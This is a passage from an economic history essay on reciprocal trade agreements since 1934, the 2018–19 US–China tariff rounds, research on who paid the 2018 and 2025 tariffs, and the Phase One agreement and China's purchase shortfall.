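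According to the League of Nations study, the London conference probably did more harm than good. So many people had placed their hopes in it that its failure helped convince each country that it must recover on its own. The study cannot measure this effect, but an ambitious truce that collapses could plausibly leave governments more distrustful than before.

### How the 1934 Act worked

From the Civil War to 1930, Congress alone set American tariffs, mostly as a single list of non-negotiable duties that applied to every country. Irwin explains in *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements* that the two parties fought over how high the duties should be but not over who should set them. The Democrats changed this after their 1932 landslide. Cordell Hull, who had written the minority report against the Hawley bill as a Tennessee congressman in 1929, was now secretary of state, and the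 agreements that followed became known by his name.

In the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of May 1934, Congress gave the president power for three years to cut existing duties by up to half in return for concessions from other countries. The president negotiated with one country at a time, and Congress did not vote on each agreement. Because individual rates no longer came before the Senate, senators could not bargain over them as they had over the sugar duty in 1930.

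Each cut then extended to other countries under the most-favoured-nation rule, but the United States could withhold it from any country that discriminated against American trade. Third countries therefore still received some cuts without making concessions in return. But the United States could now offer concessions, which weakened one of the main European objections to the rule.

Reciprocity also gave exporters a reason to defend the agreements. Suppose an agreement lowers the American duty on matches and the Swedish duty on American cars. An American match manufacturer who wants the old duty back must now persuade Congress to undo a deal that helps car manufacturers, who will lobby to keep it.

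In its first three years the programme produced agreements with Canada, the most important retaliator of 1930, and with Cuba, Brazil, Belgium, Haiti, Sweden, Colombia, Honduras, the Netherlands and Finland. The League of Nations study describes the agreements' combined effect on trade and tariffs among these countries as considerable but gives no figure.

### Why the Act lasted

Republicans had promised to repeal the Act, but Congress renewed it in 1937 and 1940, and many Republicans began to support it in the 1940s. In *Interests, Institutions, and Ideology in the Republican Conversion to Trade Liberalization, 1934-1945*, Irwin and Kroszner found little evidence that Republicans had changed their beliefs about trade. Instead, Republicans had become more sensitive to export interests, which Irwin and Kroszner think may have been due to the structure of the Act.

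The political scientists Michael Bailey, Judith Goldstein and Barry Weingast made a stronger case for the design in their 1997 article *The Institutional Roots of American Trade Policy*. They emphasised reciprocity, which tied tariff cuts at home to new markets abroad, and the voting rule. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 33 of the 96 senators in 1934 could have blocked one, whereas the Act and its renewals needed only a simple majority. In their account, the agreements increased exports, which won over more members of Congress by the next renewal.

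The three-year limit fits poorly with the common alternative explanation that Congress was restraining itself, having learned from Smoot-Hawley that it could not resist trading votes. A legislature that wanted to give up control of tariffs would probably not have scheduled another vote so soon. The repeated votes make more sense if supporters expected to have more allies each time, though they may simply have been a concession needed to pass the bill.

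Legal scholars have questioned whether the design deserves so much credit. Nzelibe (2016), in *The Illusion of the Free Trade Constitution*, points out that politicians used both delegation and reciprocity for protectionist ends in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In 1929 Hoover also wanted the power to adjust duties to match differences in production costs, once the Tariff Commission had reported. Giving the president control of tariffs does not by itself lower them. Nzelibe concludes that the link between constitutional rules and free trade depends largely on interest-group politics.

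The Act built its own support if its agreements created the new export interests. But if those interests grew mainly because the Second World War had crippled American industry's competitors, Republicans might have changed their minds under a different law as well. The agreements and the war probably both contributed. Irwin and Kroszner's finding is compatible with either explanation, which is presumably why they say only that the Act "may have been" responsible.

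### The recovery of trade

World trade recovered slowly. The League of Nations study gives these figures for its volume and for industrial production, with 1929 as 100:

| | 1929 | 1932 | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 | 1936 | 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of world trade | 100 | 75 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 86 | 97 |
| World industrial production | 100 | 70 | 78 | 86 | 96 | 111 | 119 |

Production passed its 1929 level in 1936, but trade was still below its 1929 level in 1937. Relative to industrial production, it was about 18% lower than in 1929. The study attributes the gap to new trade restrictions and to recovery programmes that concentrated on home markets. A recession and then the approach of war halted the recovery, so after eight years the world was still less open to trade than in 1929. Ten American agreements could do only a little about this. Some of the fall in American duties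 would have happened without them, because fixed duties had become heavier as prices fell and became lighter as prices recovered.

The League's staff concluded that talks between pairs or small groups of countries had cut tariffs more effectively than general conferences. A general truce gave every government a reason to wait for the others, and it gave exporters no new sales to lose if it ended. An American agreement needed only one willing partner, and once it was in force, some firms stood to lose from its repeal. The comparison is imperfect, because the truce came as prices were collapsing and the Act came after the worst of the Depression. The United States could also offer an unusually large market, unlike the three small Ouchy countries.

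Dealing with one country at a time did not always open markets. Germany used bilateral clearing agreements to tie its weaker neighbours to its own market. Under these agreements, two countries set their imports off against their exports instead of paying in foreign currency. By 1937 about 12% of world trade passed through clearings, including more than half the trade of Germany, Hungary, Romania and Turkey. The German agreements drew in trade that might have gone elsewhere, whereas the American agreements let other countries share in each tariff cut.

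## The US–China tariff rounds of 2018–19

The Act of 1934 let presidents lower tariffs without a vote in Congress on each agreement, and later laws let them raise tariffs in much the same way. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows duties on imports that threaten national security. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows duties on goods from a country that trades unfairly. Donald Trump promised in a June 2016 campaign speech to use both (Bown 2021). In March 2018 his administration taxed steel and aluminium from most of the world. The same month it finished an investigation in which it accused China of stealing American technology and pressing American firms to hand it over, and in July it began to tax Chinese goods, one list at a time.

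### Six rounds in eighteen months

The dates below are when tariffs took effect. The dollar values are for one year's trade. For the American lists, the chronology by Case Western Reserve University (2019) uses 2017 imports from China.

| American step | Goods and rate | Chinese answer | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel and aluminium, 23 March 2018 | 25% on steel, 10% on aluminium, most countries | $3.3bn of metals, food and farm goods, 2 April | 10 |
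| List 1, 6 July 2018 | $34bn at 25% | $34bn at 25% | 0 |
| List 2, 23 August 2018 | $16bn at 25% | $16bn at 25% | 0 |
| List 3, 24 September 2018 | $200bn at 10% | $60bn at 5–10% | 0 |
| List 3 increase, 10 May 2019 | Same goods, now 25% | Most of the $60bn, now up to 25%, 1 June | 22 |
| List 4A, 1 September 2019 | About $120bn at 15% | First part of a $75bn list, 5–10% | 0 |
| List 4B, due 15 December 2019 | About $160bn at 15%, never imposed | Rest of the $75bn list, never imposed | – |

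Truces in December 2018 and June 2019 only paused the tariff rounds. China's tariffs could take effect on the same day as America's because both governments published their plans in advance. On 3 April 2018 the United States listed about $50 billion of Chinese goods it planned to tax, and China listed $50 billion of American goods the next day. According to Bloomberg's *The Trade War Is On* (2018), China announced its response to List 3 on 18 September, six days before either side's new tariffs began.

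China also complained to the WTO, but it retaliated without waiting for a ruling. In a repeated tariff game, quick and certain retaliation should deter a breach. China's retaliation was quick and certain, but the United States went ahead anyway, sometimes citing it as the reason. In June 2018 Trump threatened the $200 billion list if China retaliated against the first one. On 23 August 2019, hours after China announced its response to List 4, Trump raised the planned rate on that list from 10% to 15%.

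By the third tariff list, China could no longer match the United States dollar for dollar. In 2017 the United States bought $518 billion of goods from China and sold it $129 billion (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026, *Tariffs in 2025*). The third list put US tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods, and China responded with tariffs on $60 billion of US goods, at lower rates. This brought the total value of US goods under its tariffs to more than $110 billion. Much of the rest was aircraft, chips and other goods that Chinese firms could not easily buy elsewhere.

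China therefore turned to other means in 2019. It raised the rates on goods it already taxed. In May it announced a blacklist of "unreliable" foreign firms, and state media hinted at restrictions on rare earths, a threat that China did not carry out until 2025. In August the central bank let the yuan fall past seven to the dollar for the first time in over a decade, and Chinese buyers suspended purchases of American farm goods. China had also cut its ordinary duties on many products from other countries, which reduced the cost of the trade war for Chinese buyers and put American sellers at a further disadvantage.

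By December 2019 the average American tariff on Chinese goods had risen from 2.6% to 11.3%, and the average Chinese tariff on American goods from 6.6% to 17.9%. In Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's comparison, the whole American increase of 2018–19 was about the same size as Smoot-Hawley as a share of the economy. It raised the average tariff by only about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5 points in 1930, but imports were 11% of GDP instead of 2.7%.

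### Who paid the 2018 tariffs

*The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (Amiti, Redding and Weinstein, 2019) found that US buyers bore almost all of the tariffs (a pass-through of about 100%), although Trump often said that China was paying them. The paper used US customs data, which sort each month's imports into about 16,000 products by country of origin. Dividing value by quantity gives an average price before duty for each product and country, such as baseball gloves made in China. If foreign sellers had borne part of the tariff, this price would have fallen when the tariff began. The paper compared price changes for taxed and untaxed goods and found no such fall.

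By December 2018, American buyers were paying an extra $3.2 billion a month in duties. The Treasury collected that money, so the country as a whole did not lose it. It did lose a further $1.4 billion a month from purchases that buyers gave up because of the tariffs. The formula for this loss is:

loss = ½ × value of imports after the tariff × tariff rate × (fall in quantity ÷ remaining quantity)

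Suppose a 25% tariff cuts imports of a $1 million machine from 140 to 100. Each of the 40 missing machines was worth between $1 million and $1.25 million to its buyer, who would have bought it at the old price but not with the tariff added. Buyers lost an average of $125,000 of benefit per missing machine, for a total of $5 million. The formula gives the same answer: ½ × $100 million × 0.25 × 0.4.

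*The Return to Protectionism* (Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues, 2020) used monthly tariff and trade data from January 2017 to April 2019 to compare imports of the same product from taxed and untaxed countries. A tariff separates the price buyers pay from the price sellers receive, so a single tariff change can be used to estimate how both respond. Imports of the taxed varieties fell by 31.7%, but their pre-duty prices did not change, so pass-through to buyers was again complete.

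The tariffs cost American buyers $51 billion a year, or 0.27% of GDP. This is the product of imports' share of the economy (about 15%), the share of imports the tariffs hit (13%), and the average tariff increase on those imports (14 percentage points). American producers gained $9.4 billion from higher prices and the Treasury gained most of the rest, which left a net loss of $7.2 billion, or 0.04% of GDP, too small to distinguish statistically from zero. In the model, the US would have gained $0.5 billion if no country had retaliated, but that estimate is equally uncertain.

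Average prices from customs data can mislead if the mix of goods changes. *Tariff Passthrough at the Border and at the Store* (Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using prices that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects for individual imported items over time. A 20% tariff raised the total price an importer paid by about 19%, so pass-through was close to 95%. Prices at large retailers generally rose much less, which suggests that shops accepted lower margins. Some shops had also stocked up before the tariffs began, so retail prices might have risen more later. The study does not estimate the effect on national welfare.

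The two teams disagree about who paid China's tariffs on American goods. Fajgelbaum and colleagues found that foreign buyers paid them in full, whereas Cavallo and colleagues found that American exporters cut their prices. Timing may explain some of the difference. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal later estimated that prices of targeted American exports were about 5% lower after a year, although their quarterly estimates show no cut.

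If the tariffs pushed down the yuan or Chinese wages, every Chinese good would become somewhat cheaper, taxed or not, and all these comparisons between goods could miss the drop. The yuan did weaken, but Cavallo and colleagues found that dollar import prices responded little to exchange rates, so this probably did not change the result much.

### Pass-through in 2025

In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on nearly every country, and its average tariff went from 2.4% to 9.6%. Actual rates rose much less than announced ones, partly because goods already at sea were exempt and many products were excluded. *The Incidence of Tariffs* (Gopinath and Neiman, 2025) puts the announced rate in September at 27.4% and the rate importers paid at 14.1%. A calculation based on announced rates would therefore count exemptions as price cuts by foreign sellers.

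Most economists who used actual tariff rates found that Americans again paid nearly all of the cost. Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues at the New York Fed repeated the earlier method in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026). The think tank ITIF (2026) reports their results by period. Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues used data on more than 25 million shipments in *America's own goal* (2026).

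| Study | Pass-through, 2018–19 | Pass-through, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amiti and colleagues | 100% | 94% to August, 86% by November |
| Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal | 87% | 90% |
| Gopinath and Neiman | 80% | 94% |
| Hinz and colleagues | – | 96% |

The table shows no consistent change. Amiti and colleagues find a fall, Gopinath and Neiman find a rise, and the difference between the Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal figures is well within their margin of error. Gopinath and Neiman think their 2025 figure is higher partly because they could follow prices for only a few months. The published version of their paper gives 92%. If foreign sellers cut prices slowly, the fall in the New York Fed's estimates by November may be an early sign of those cuts.

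*Tariff Incidence and Market Power*, by Caroline Freund, is the main dissent. It finds that foreign exporters absorbed 40–50% of the 2025 increases. Most studies weight every product-country pair equally, so a textile code with $300 of annual imports counts as much as $82 billion of cars. Freund weighted the pairs by import value and found that US buyers paid only 53%. The largest suppliers, which have the most to lose in the American market, cut their prices most.

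Weighting cannot be the whole explanation, because Gopinath and Neiman also tried it and still got 88% for 2025. Another possible cause is that buyers moved to cheaper products, which lowers the average price even if no seller cuts any price. This could reconcile two findings on toys. WITA's *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*, a summary of Freund's research, reports that Chinese exporters of toys and dolls cut prices by 22% when their tariff rose by 28 points. Gopinath and Neiman used a government index that follows items of constant quality, and found pass-through of 105% for toys, dolls and games, nearly 80% of which came from China.

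*Tariff Pass-Through and Import Reallocation* (Ahn, Rotunno and Ruta, 2026) finds a similar pattern across countries. Pass-through was complete for a given product from a given country, but importers shifted towards cheaper suppliers. This lowers what they pay, though they may get a worse product. Freund's method removes some of these shifts but perhaps not all, so the result is useful evidence that large exporters absorbed some of the tariff, but nearly half looks like an upper estimate of how much.

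Two studies have also reopened the question of who paid the 2018–19 tariffs. Ganapati and Hottman (2026), in *Did Foreigners Pay America's Tariffs?*, point out that small shipments cost more per unit and that tariffs made shipments smaller. Excluding that effect, pass-through was 60%. The prices American buyers paid still rose one-for-one with the tariff, but part of the increase was the cost of smaller orders, and exporters were cutting their margins. Fan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Tariff Pass-through in the Trade War*, used Chinese firm-level records and found that the quarter of exporters with the highest prices cut them by 0.17 points for each point of tariff. Firms with lower prices were more likely to leave the American market, which raised the average price of the goods still on sale and hid the cuts.

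Tariffs raise retail prices slowly, and by less than the tariff rate because the import price is only part of what a customer pays. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) estimates that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices. Over a third of this effect was indirect, through more expensive inputs and higher markups at American producers, and this part took nine to twelve months to appear. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal report that Cavallo's later work on prices at five retailers found an increase of about 20% of the tariff by early September 2025. That would be complete pass-through if imports make up a fifth of the retail price.

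### Why escalate if the tariff does not pay

With complete pass-through, a country that raises tariffs alone gets no terms-of-trade gain and only loses the benefit of the purchases its buyers abandon. It would then do better to keep its tariffs low whatever its rival did, so there would be no Prisoner's Dilemma.

When tariffs lead buyers to switch to American goods, those goods become more expensive, including for foreigners. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal could not tell from the data whether this happened in 2025. They calculated that the 2025 tariffs lowered American welfare by 0.13% of GDP if it did not and raised it by 0.10% if it did. If every country had retaliated in kind, the 0.10% gain would have become a 0.34% loss. Even a 0.10% gain is a weak reason to fight most of the world over trade. The Supreme Court later struck down many of the tariffs, and importers are now receiving refunds.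 Durante and York point out in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated* that the US government therefore keeps no revenue gain from those tariffs.

Other motives explain the tariffs better. Tariffs redistribute a lot of income within a country even when total income barely changes, and Fajgelbaum and colleagues found that the American tariffs of 2018 favoured goods made in politically competitive counties. Tariffs can also serve as leverage, because a Chinese firm that holds its price still loses orders, and the administration was demanding changes in Chinese policy on technology and intellectual property. Tariffs used this way hurt both countries, so the outcome depends on which government can tolerate the damage for longer.

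Keeping such a tariff could also work as a costly signal of resolve, because the government is taxing its own buyers, but only if the government knows that they are the ones paying. Trump's repeated claim that China paid weakens the signal, because a leader who thinks a tariff costs the country nothing shows little resolve by keeping it.

### Retaliation, jobs and votes

China's tariffs fell heavily on agriculture, which is concentrated in Republican counties. In the model of Fajgelbaum and colleagues, workers in traded industries in heavily Republican counties lost the most. China may have chosen its targets for political reasons, but soybeans, the largest American farm export to China, also made economic sense as a target because Brazil could supply them instead.

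Thiemo Fetzer and Carlo Schwarz, in *Tariffs and Politics*, compared the goods each retaliator taxed with many simulated alternatives. The actual retaliation fell more heavily on areas that supported Trump than chance would predict. The European Union achieved this while limiting the damage to its own economy, whereas China seems to have put political targeting first. Sung Eun Kim and Yotam Margalit, in *Tariffs as Electoral Weapons*, found that China targeted goods made in Republican counties, particularly in closely contested congressional districts. China had the most choice of goods in its early tariff lists. By the third list, it was taxing most of what it could, so it could target only by varying the rates.

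Kim and Margalit also found that the targeted areas turned against Republicans in the 2018 midterm elections. Local campaigns told voters about the trade war, and voters increasingly blamed Republicans for it. In *Did Trump's Trade War Impact the 2018 Election?*, Emily Blanchard, Chad Bown and Davin Chor found a similar pattern across counties. Republicans lost support where retaliation hit, mostly because of the farm tariffs, and did not gain noticeably where American tariffs protected local industry. Blanchard, Bown and Chor estimate that the trade war could account for about five of the 40 House seats Republicans lost, and health care for about eight. China's tariffs may therefore have hurt the party without deciding the election.

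*Help for the Heartland?*, by David Autor, Anne Beck, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, covers a longer period and finds a different political pattern. Residents of the areas that American tariffs protected most became less likely to identify as Democrats and more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. Yet employment in those areas grew no faster than elsewhere, as Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal summarise the result, and it fell in the areas that China's retaliation hit hardest. Other research on industries suggests that protection helped so little because tariffs on parts and materials raised American manufacturers' costs and retaliation cut their exports.

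These findings conflict less than they seem to. The midterm studies mainly detect anger over lost exports, a few months after the losses began. Autor and colleagues compare areas by how much protection they received, and they look two years later, after large farm subsidies had arrived and a deal with China had been signed. They suggest that voters were rewarding the government for taking their side, even though the jobs had not come. If so, the lack of economic benefit did little to reduce the political benefit, and retaliation aimed at a leader's supporters may not be very effective when those supporters approve of the fight.

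### Whether pain restrained either government

Domestic harm from the trade war affected the details of US tariffs more than the decision to raise them. The administration announced $12 billion of aid for farmers in July 2018 and another $16 billion in May 2019. That same month, six months after the midterm losses, it raised the List 3 rate to 25%. The aid covered only part of the harm, but it reduced the pressure that China's farm tariffs were meant to create. The government also granted exclusions from the new duties for roughly 15% of the targeted imports.

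Concern for consumers had some influence on the timing of tariffs. List 4 was the first to fall largely on finished consumer goods, and in August 2019 the administration postponed until December the part that included phones, laptops and many toys. Trump said the delay was for the Christmas season, in case the tariffs affected American shoppers. The postponed goods were mostly those for which China supplied at least three-quarters of American imports, so buyers had few alternatives. This is the clearest case of expected harm at home delaying an American escalation.

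China's government did not face competitive elections, but its economy suffered as well. Davin Chor and Bingjing Li used satellite images of lights at night to estimate local economic activity, and found that each extra percentage point of exposure to American tariffs dimmed an area's lights by 0.59%. Up to 70% of the population lived in areas with almost no direct exposure, while income per head fell by about 2.5% in the worst-hit areas, where 2.5% of the population lived. China kept retaliating throughout, but economic harm limited its tariffs much as it limited the American lists. China set lower rates than the United States and did not tax some of the imports its industries needed most.

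### Goods that changed their route

The tariffs reduced direct trade. China supplied 22% of American goods imports at the end of 2017, about 12% at the end of 2024 and 8% in September 2025, according to Gopinath and Neiman. The share continued to fall between 2021 and 2024, when tariff rates barely changed. Firms that had started looking for other suppliers evidently kept looking, as firms usually do.

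Total American imports, however, stayed close to 11% of GDP, so the United States mostly replaced Chinese goods with goods from elsewhere. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal calculate that the rest of East Asia and the Pacific raised its share of American imports from about 18.5% in December 2017 to 34.1% in December 2025. Vietnam gained especially because its factories could make close substitutes for Chinese products.

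It is hard to say how much of this is still indirect trade with China. According to Case Western Reserve University, the Section 301 tariffs apply to goods made or "substantially transformed" in China, wherever they are shipped from. A Chinese product that passes through a Vietnamese port is still subject to the duty, and relabelling it as Vietnamese is fraud. But if a Vietnamese factory turns Chinese parts into a new product, that product can legally count as Vietnamese. US customs records then show less trade with China, although much of the value may still come from there.

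Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor named this shift the "great reallocation" in 2023. They found that Vietnam and Mexico gained the most as China lost ground, but Chinese trade with and investment in both countries also grew. They therefore doubted that the United States had become much less dependent on supply chains linked to China. Import prices also rose. Where China's share of US imports of a product fell by 5 percentage points, prices rose by about 10% for goods from Vietnam and 3% for goods from Mexico. These figures are correlations, and some of the increase may reflect better products, but they suggest a cost beyond the tariff payments.

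Sellers could also avoid the tariffs by shipping small parcels. Until 2025 an American could import up to $800 of goods a day duty-free, and Chinese online sellers increasingly shipped straight to customers. The United States ended this exemption for Chinese shipments in May 2025 and for all countries in August. The number of low-value shipments fell from 1.36 billion in 2024 to about 940 million in 2025.

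## The 2018–19 truces and the Phase One agreement

The United States and China paused their tariff rounds twice, in December 2018 and June 2019, and signed a partial trade agreement, known as Phase One, in January 2020. The first pause lasted 160 days and the second 33. The agreement stopped the rounds for more than four years, although China fell far short of its main promise and most of the tariffs stayed in place.

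### The Buenos Aires pause

Presidents Trump and Xi met over dinner in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, at the end of a G20 summit. The United States had already taxed three lists of Chinese goods, and Trump was threatening to tax another $267 billion worth, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American tariff on the largest list, worth $200 billion, was due to rise from 10% to 25% on 1 January. Trump put off the increase while the two governments negotiated but kept existing tariffs in place, the Inquirer reported in *US agrees to suspend new China tariffs for 90 days* (2018).

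The two sides described the purpose of the talks differently. The White House wanted "structural changes" in China. Chinese officials said the talks would work towards removing all the additional tariffs, according to Thai PBS World's *US, China agree on trade war ceasefire after Trump, Xi summit*. Leaving the purpose unsettled probably made the pause easier to agree, since each leader could report a success at home, but the negotiators still had to decide which aim came first.

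The White House also publicly committed to raising the rate to 25% if there was no agreement after 90 days, a deadline that fell on 1 March. Negotiators held three rounds of high-level talks without finishing a deal, and on 25 February the United States postponed the increase, according to the Chinese government's account in China Daily. Letting the date pass did Trump little political harm because talks were still going on. But Chinese negotiators could reasonably have concluded that American deadlines were flexible, which may have made the next threat less believable.

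### The collapse of the talks in May 2019

On Friday 3 May 2019, a diplomatic cable from Beijing arrived in Washington with edits to the nearly 150-page draft agreement. *China backtracked on nearly all aspects of U.S. trade deal* (Lawder, Mason and Martina, 2019) cites three American officials and three private-sector sources briefed on the talks, who said that in each of the seven chapters China had deleted its commitments to change its laws. The commitments covered theft of intellectual property and trade secrets, forced technology transfer, competition policy, access to financial services, and currency manipulation.

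On Sunday, 5 May 2019, Trump announced that the 10% tariff would rise to 25% that Friday. In posts that The Hill reproduced in *China reverses on key parts of US trade deal* (2019), he complained that the talks were moving too slowly "as they attempt to renegotiate". Vice Premier Liu He still came to Washington and defended China's changes to the draft deal. American negotiators rejected his arguments, according to Lawder's *U.S.-China trade talks stall over draft deal revisions* (2019), and the higher rate took effect on 10 May.

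In June, China blamed the United States in a white paper, *China's Position on the China-US Economic and Trade Consultations* (2019), which accused Washington of going back on its commitments three times. DW's *Trade war 'hasn't made America great again,' says China* reports that China also claimed to have kept its own word through eleven rounds of talks. At the white paper's launch, Vice-Minister of Commerce Wang Shouwen denied that China had backtracked, according to China's State Council (2019).

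The American and Chinese accounts differ more over what the edits meant than over whether China made them. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called working out disagreements a "process of negotiation". A Chinese official told Reuters that American demands had become harsher, and that changing a law in China requires special procedures that take time. Since neither government had signed the draft, China broke no agreement by editing it, but the edits removed what the American side considered the core of the deal. The claim that American demands had become harsher is hard to assess because neither government has published the successive drafts.

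The quarrel stemmed from a commitment problem. Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative, insisted on changes in law because American officials thought China had broken earlier promises of reform, and a published law is easier to check and harder to reverse than an administrative order. Liu asked the Americans to trust China to act through regulations. China had a similar reason for caution, because Lighthizer wanted an enforcement system modelled on economic sanctions. Under that system, China might have rewritten its laws and still faced new tariffs whenever Washington was dissatisfied.

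### The Osaka pause

Trump and Xi met again at the G20 summit in Osaka on 29 June 2019 and agreed to restart the talks. The United States held off on tariffs on the remaining $300 billion or so of Chinese goods, this time without a deadline, but kept the 25% rate on goods already taxed. Trump also expected China to buy more American farm goods, but the two leaders signed no joint text specifying amounts or dates.

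Talks in Shanghai at the end of July made little progress. On 1 August Trump announced a 10% tariff, starting in September, on the remaining goods, complaining that China had not made the farm purchases. China retaliated that month.

The pause with a deadline lasted almost five times as long as the one without, but two cases are too few to show that deadlines help. Both pauses ended when the American government decided that China had gone back on commitments that existed only in an unsigned draft or a conversation, so outsiders could not check either complaint.

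### What the agreement contained

In December 2019, two days before another round of tariffs was due, the governments announced their next deal, a partial one that they later signed. The United States suspended that round and halved the rate on List 4A, the goods it had taxed since September, from 15% to 7.5%. According to the legal news site JD Supra, it kept the 25% tariffs on the three earlier lists and left their removal to a possible Phase Two. The law firm Covington's *U.S.-China "Phase One" Trade Deal* (2020) lists six substantive chapters, none of which deals with tariffs. Each government therefore remained free to reverse its tariff cuts.

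The main numerical promise was that China would buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than at the 2017 rate. The U.S. and Chinese governments' *Economic and Trade Agreement* (2020) divided the increase as follows:

| Increase over 2017, $ billion | 2020 | 2021 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | 32.9 | 44.8 | 77.7 |
| Farm goods | 12.5 | 19.5 | 32.0 |
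| Energy | 18.5 | 33.9 | 52.4 |
| Services | 12.8 | 25.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 76.7 | 123.3 | 200.0 |

The Wire China (2022) puts the whole commitment, including the 2017 level, at $502.4 billion. That implies purchases of about $151 billion in 2017, so the target for 2021 was about 82% higher. The agreement required China to "ensure" the purchases but also specified market prices and commercial considerations, and a government that controls only some of the buyers cannot fully guarantee both.

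The other chapters set rules, and almost all the new duties fell on China. In article after article the United States merely affirmed that its existing measures already gave equivalent treatment. China promised, among other things, to:

- let prosecutors open trade-secret cases without first proving the owner's actual losses;
- lengthen patents to make up for unreasonable delays in granting them;
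- remove limits on foreign ownership of insurers, securities firms, fund managers and futures firms by 1 April 2020;
- refrain from devaluing its currency for competitive advantage.

Many of these clauses set an outcome and let China choose whether to reach it by law or regulation, which was closer to what Liu had asked for in May. The agreement dropped the earlier draft's competition chapter. American complaints about China's state-led economy remained, and Freking and Wiseman (2020) noted in *Read the full U.S.-China 'Phase 1' trade agreement* that the deal left the fundamental differences unresolved.

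### Enforcement without a judge

The US and Chinese governments set up their own system for complaints. A government that thought the other was breaking the agreement could send a written complaint to the other's enforcement office, which had ten working days to assess it. Officials then had until day 21 to settle the dispute, and their deputy ministers had until day 45. If they failed, the US trade representative and a Chinese vice premier had to meet within 30 days of a request. After further consultations, the complaining government could suspend one of its obligations or take a "proportionate" measure of its own choosing, such as a tariff.

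The accused government had to accept the measure without retaliating unless it thought the other government had acted in bad faith, in which case its only remedy was to withdraw from the agreement.

The Phase One agreement's dispute procedure could be much faster than the WTO's. A complaint could reach the two ministers in about 75 days, or within 30 if either declared it urgent. But the purchase targets covered whole calendar years, so China could fall behind for most of a year before missing one.

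The system also had no neutral judge. *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, noted that each government could decide for itself that the other was in violation. The Trump administration was already imposing tariffs on that basis, so the post questioned what the dispute clause added. It also expressed doubt that China would respond differently to a new tariff just because the agreement allowed it.

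The United States created its enforcement office on 14 February 2020, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2020). Complaints were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often either side made one. The United States did not raise tariffs over China's missed purchases. One likely reason is that tariffs would have left China to choose between accepting them and withdrawing from the agreement, which made them a clumsy response to a shortfall, especially one with a plausible excuse. New tariffs would also have cost American buyers money.

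### What China bought

In his final count, Chad Bown, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, found that China bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion it had promised to buy, or 57%. That was about $14 billion less than if its purchases had stayed at their 2017 level, so China bought none of the additional $200 billion. Mullen reported in *US-China trade deal a ‘historic failure’* that farm goods came closest, at 83% of the commitment. State-owned trading firms handle much of China's grain and soybean buying, which may have made the farm commitment easier to meet.

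China signed the agreement as the pandemic was taking hold. In *Trump's trade deal with China*, a newspaper column on Bown's study, Hiltzik (2022) reports that business travel fell by 90% and that tourism, a large part of the services China had promised to buy, stopped. Bown wrote that the pandemic "undermined any chance of success". If an unforeseeable event delayed either side, the agreement gave that side a right to consultations but did not cancel the targets.

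The pandemic cannot explain the whole shortfall. Services, where its damage was most obvious, made up less than a fifth of the promised increase. The energy targets were ambitious from the start. China had been buying about $8 billion of American energy a year, and the 2021 target was roughly five times that. Oil executives told Trump's aides soon after the deal that they could not supply that much. Boeing's sales had collapsed after two crashes of its 737 Max. Tesla and BMW had moved some production for the Chinese market out of the United States, partly to escape the tariffs, so the trade war itself had reduced Chinese demand for American exports.

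The timing also suggests that the pandemic made an already large shortfall larger. Bown found that China's goods purchases were more than 40% below target in 2020, and Fortune (2021) reported the Peterson Institute's view that the pandemic was only partly to blame. The gap over the two years together was about as wide. Before a 2026 summit, Bown told the news site Semafor that the commitments had been "completely unrealistic", though the deal had halted a trade war.

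A purchase target is easy to measure, but a missed target does not show whether the buyer was unwilling or unable to meet it. In Riezman's model, governments punish low imports even when chance may be the cause, but Washington accepted China's shortfall under the Phase One agreement.

China kept some of the more specific promises. It opened securities and fund management to full foreign ownership by the April 2020 deadline, and American Express received a licence to clear card payments that June. In October 2020 China amended its patent law to extend delayed patents. The government had the power to take these steps, and foreigners could easily see whether it had. It was harder to see whether Chinese courts and officials applied the new rules fairly.

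Most tariffs also stayed in place after the agreement. Bown estimates that the average American tariff on Chinese goods was then about 19.3%, up from about 3% before the trade war. Such averages depend on how the goods are weighted, and Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's is lower. By either estimate, the tariffs were several times their old level, and the Biden administration kept them when it took office in 2021.

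### How firms' behaviour reveals what they expected

A truce affects trade partly through what firms expect to follow it. Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2025) measured those expectations in *Trade war and peace* by using the fact that exporters must invest ahead. A Chinese firm spends money to find American customers and must keep spending each year to retain them. Under the same tariff, the firm may hold on through a bad year if it expects the tariff to end soon, but it will stop investing and eventually leave if it expects the tariff to last.

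For each product, the team calculated how much the trade war had raised the tariff on Chinese goods, and the gap between the normal tariff and the rate in the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. The United States still charges the Smoot-Hawley rates on goods from countries without normal trade relations, which included China until 1980 and have included Russia and Belarus since 2022. The tariff increase and the gap are almost uncorrelated across products, so trade data can separate the effect of the trade war tariffs from the effect of fear that China would lose normal trade relations.

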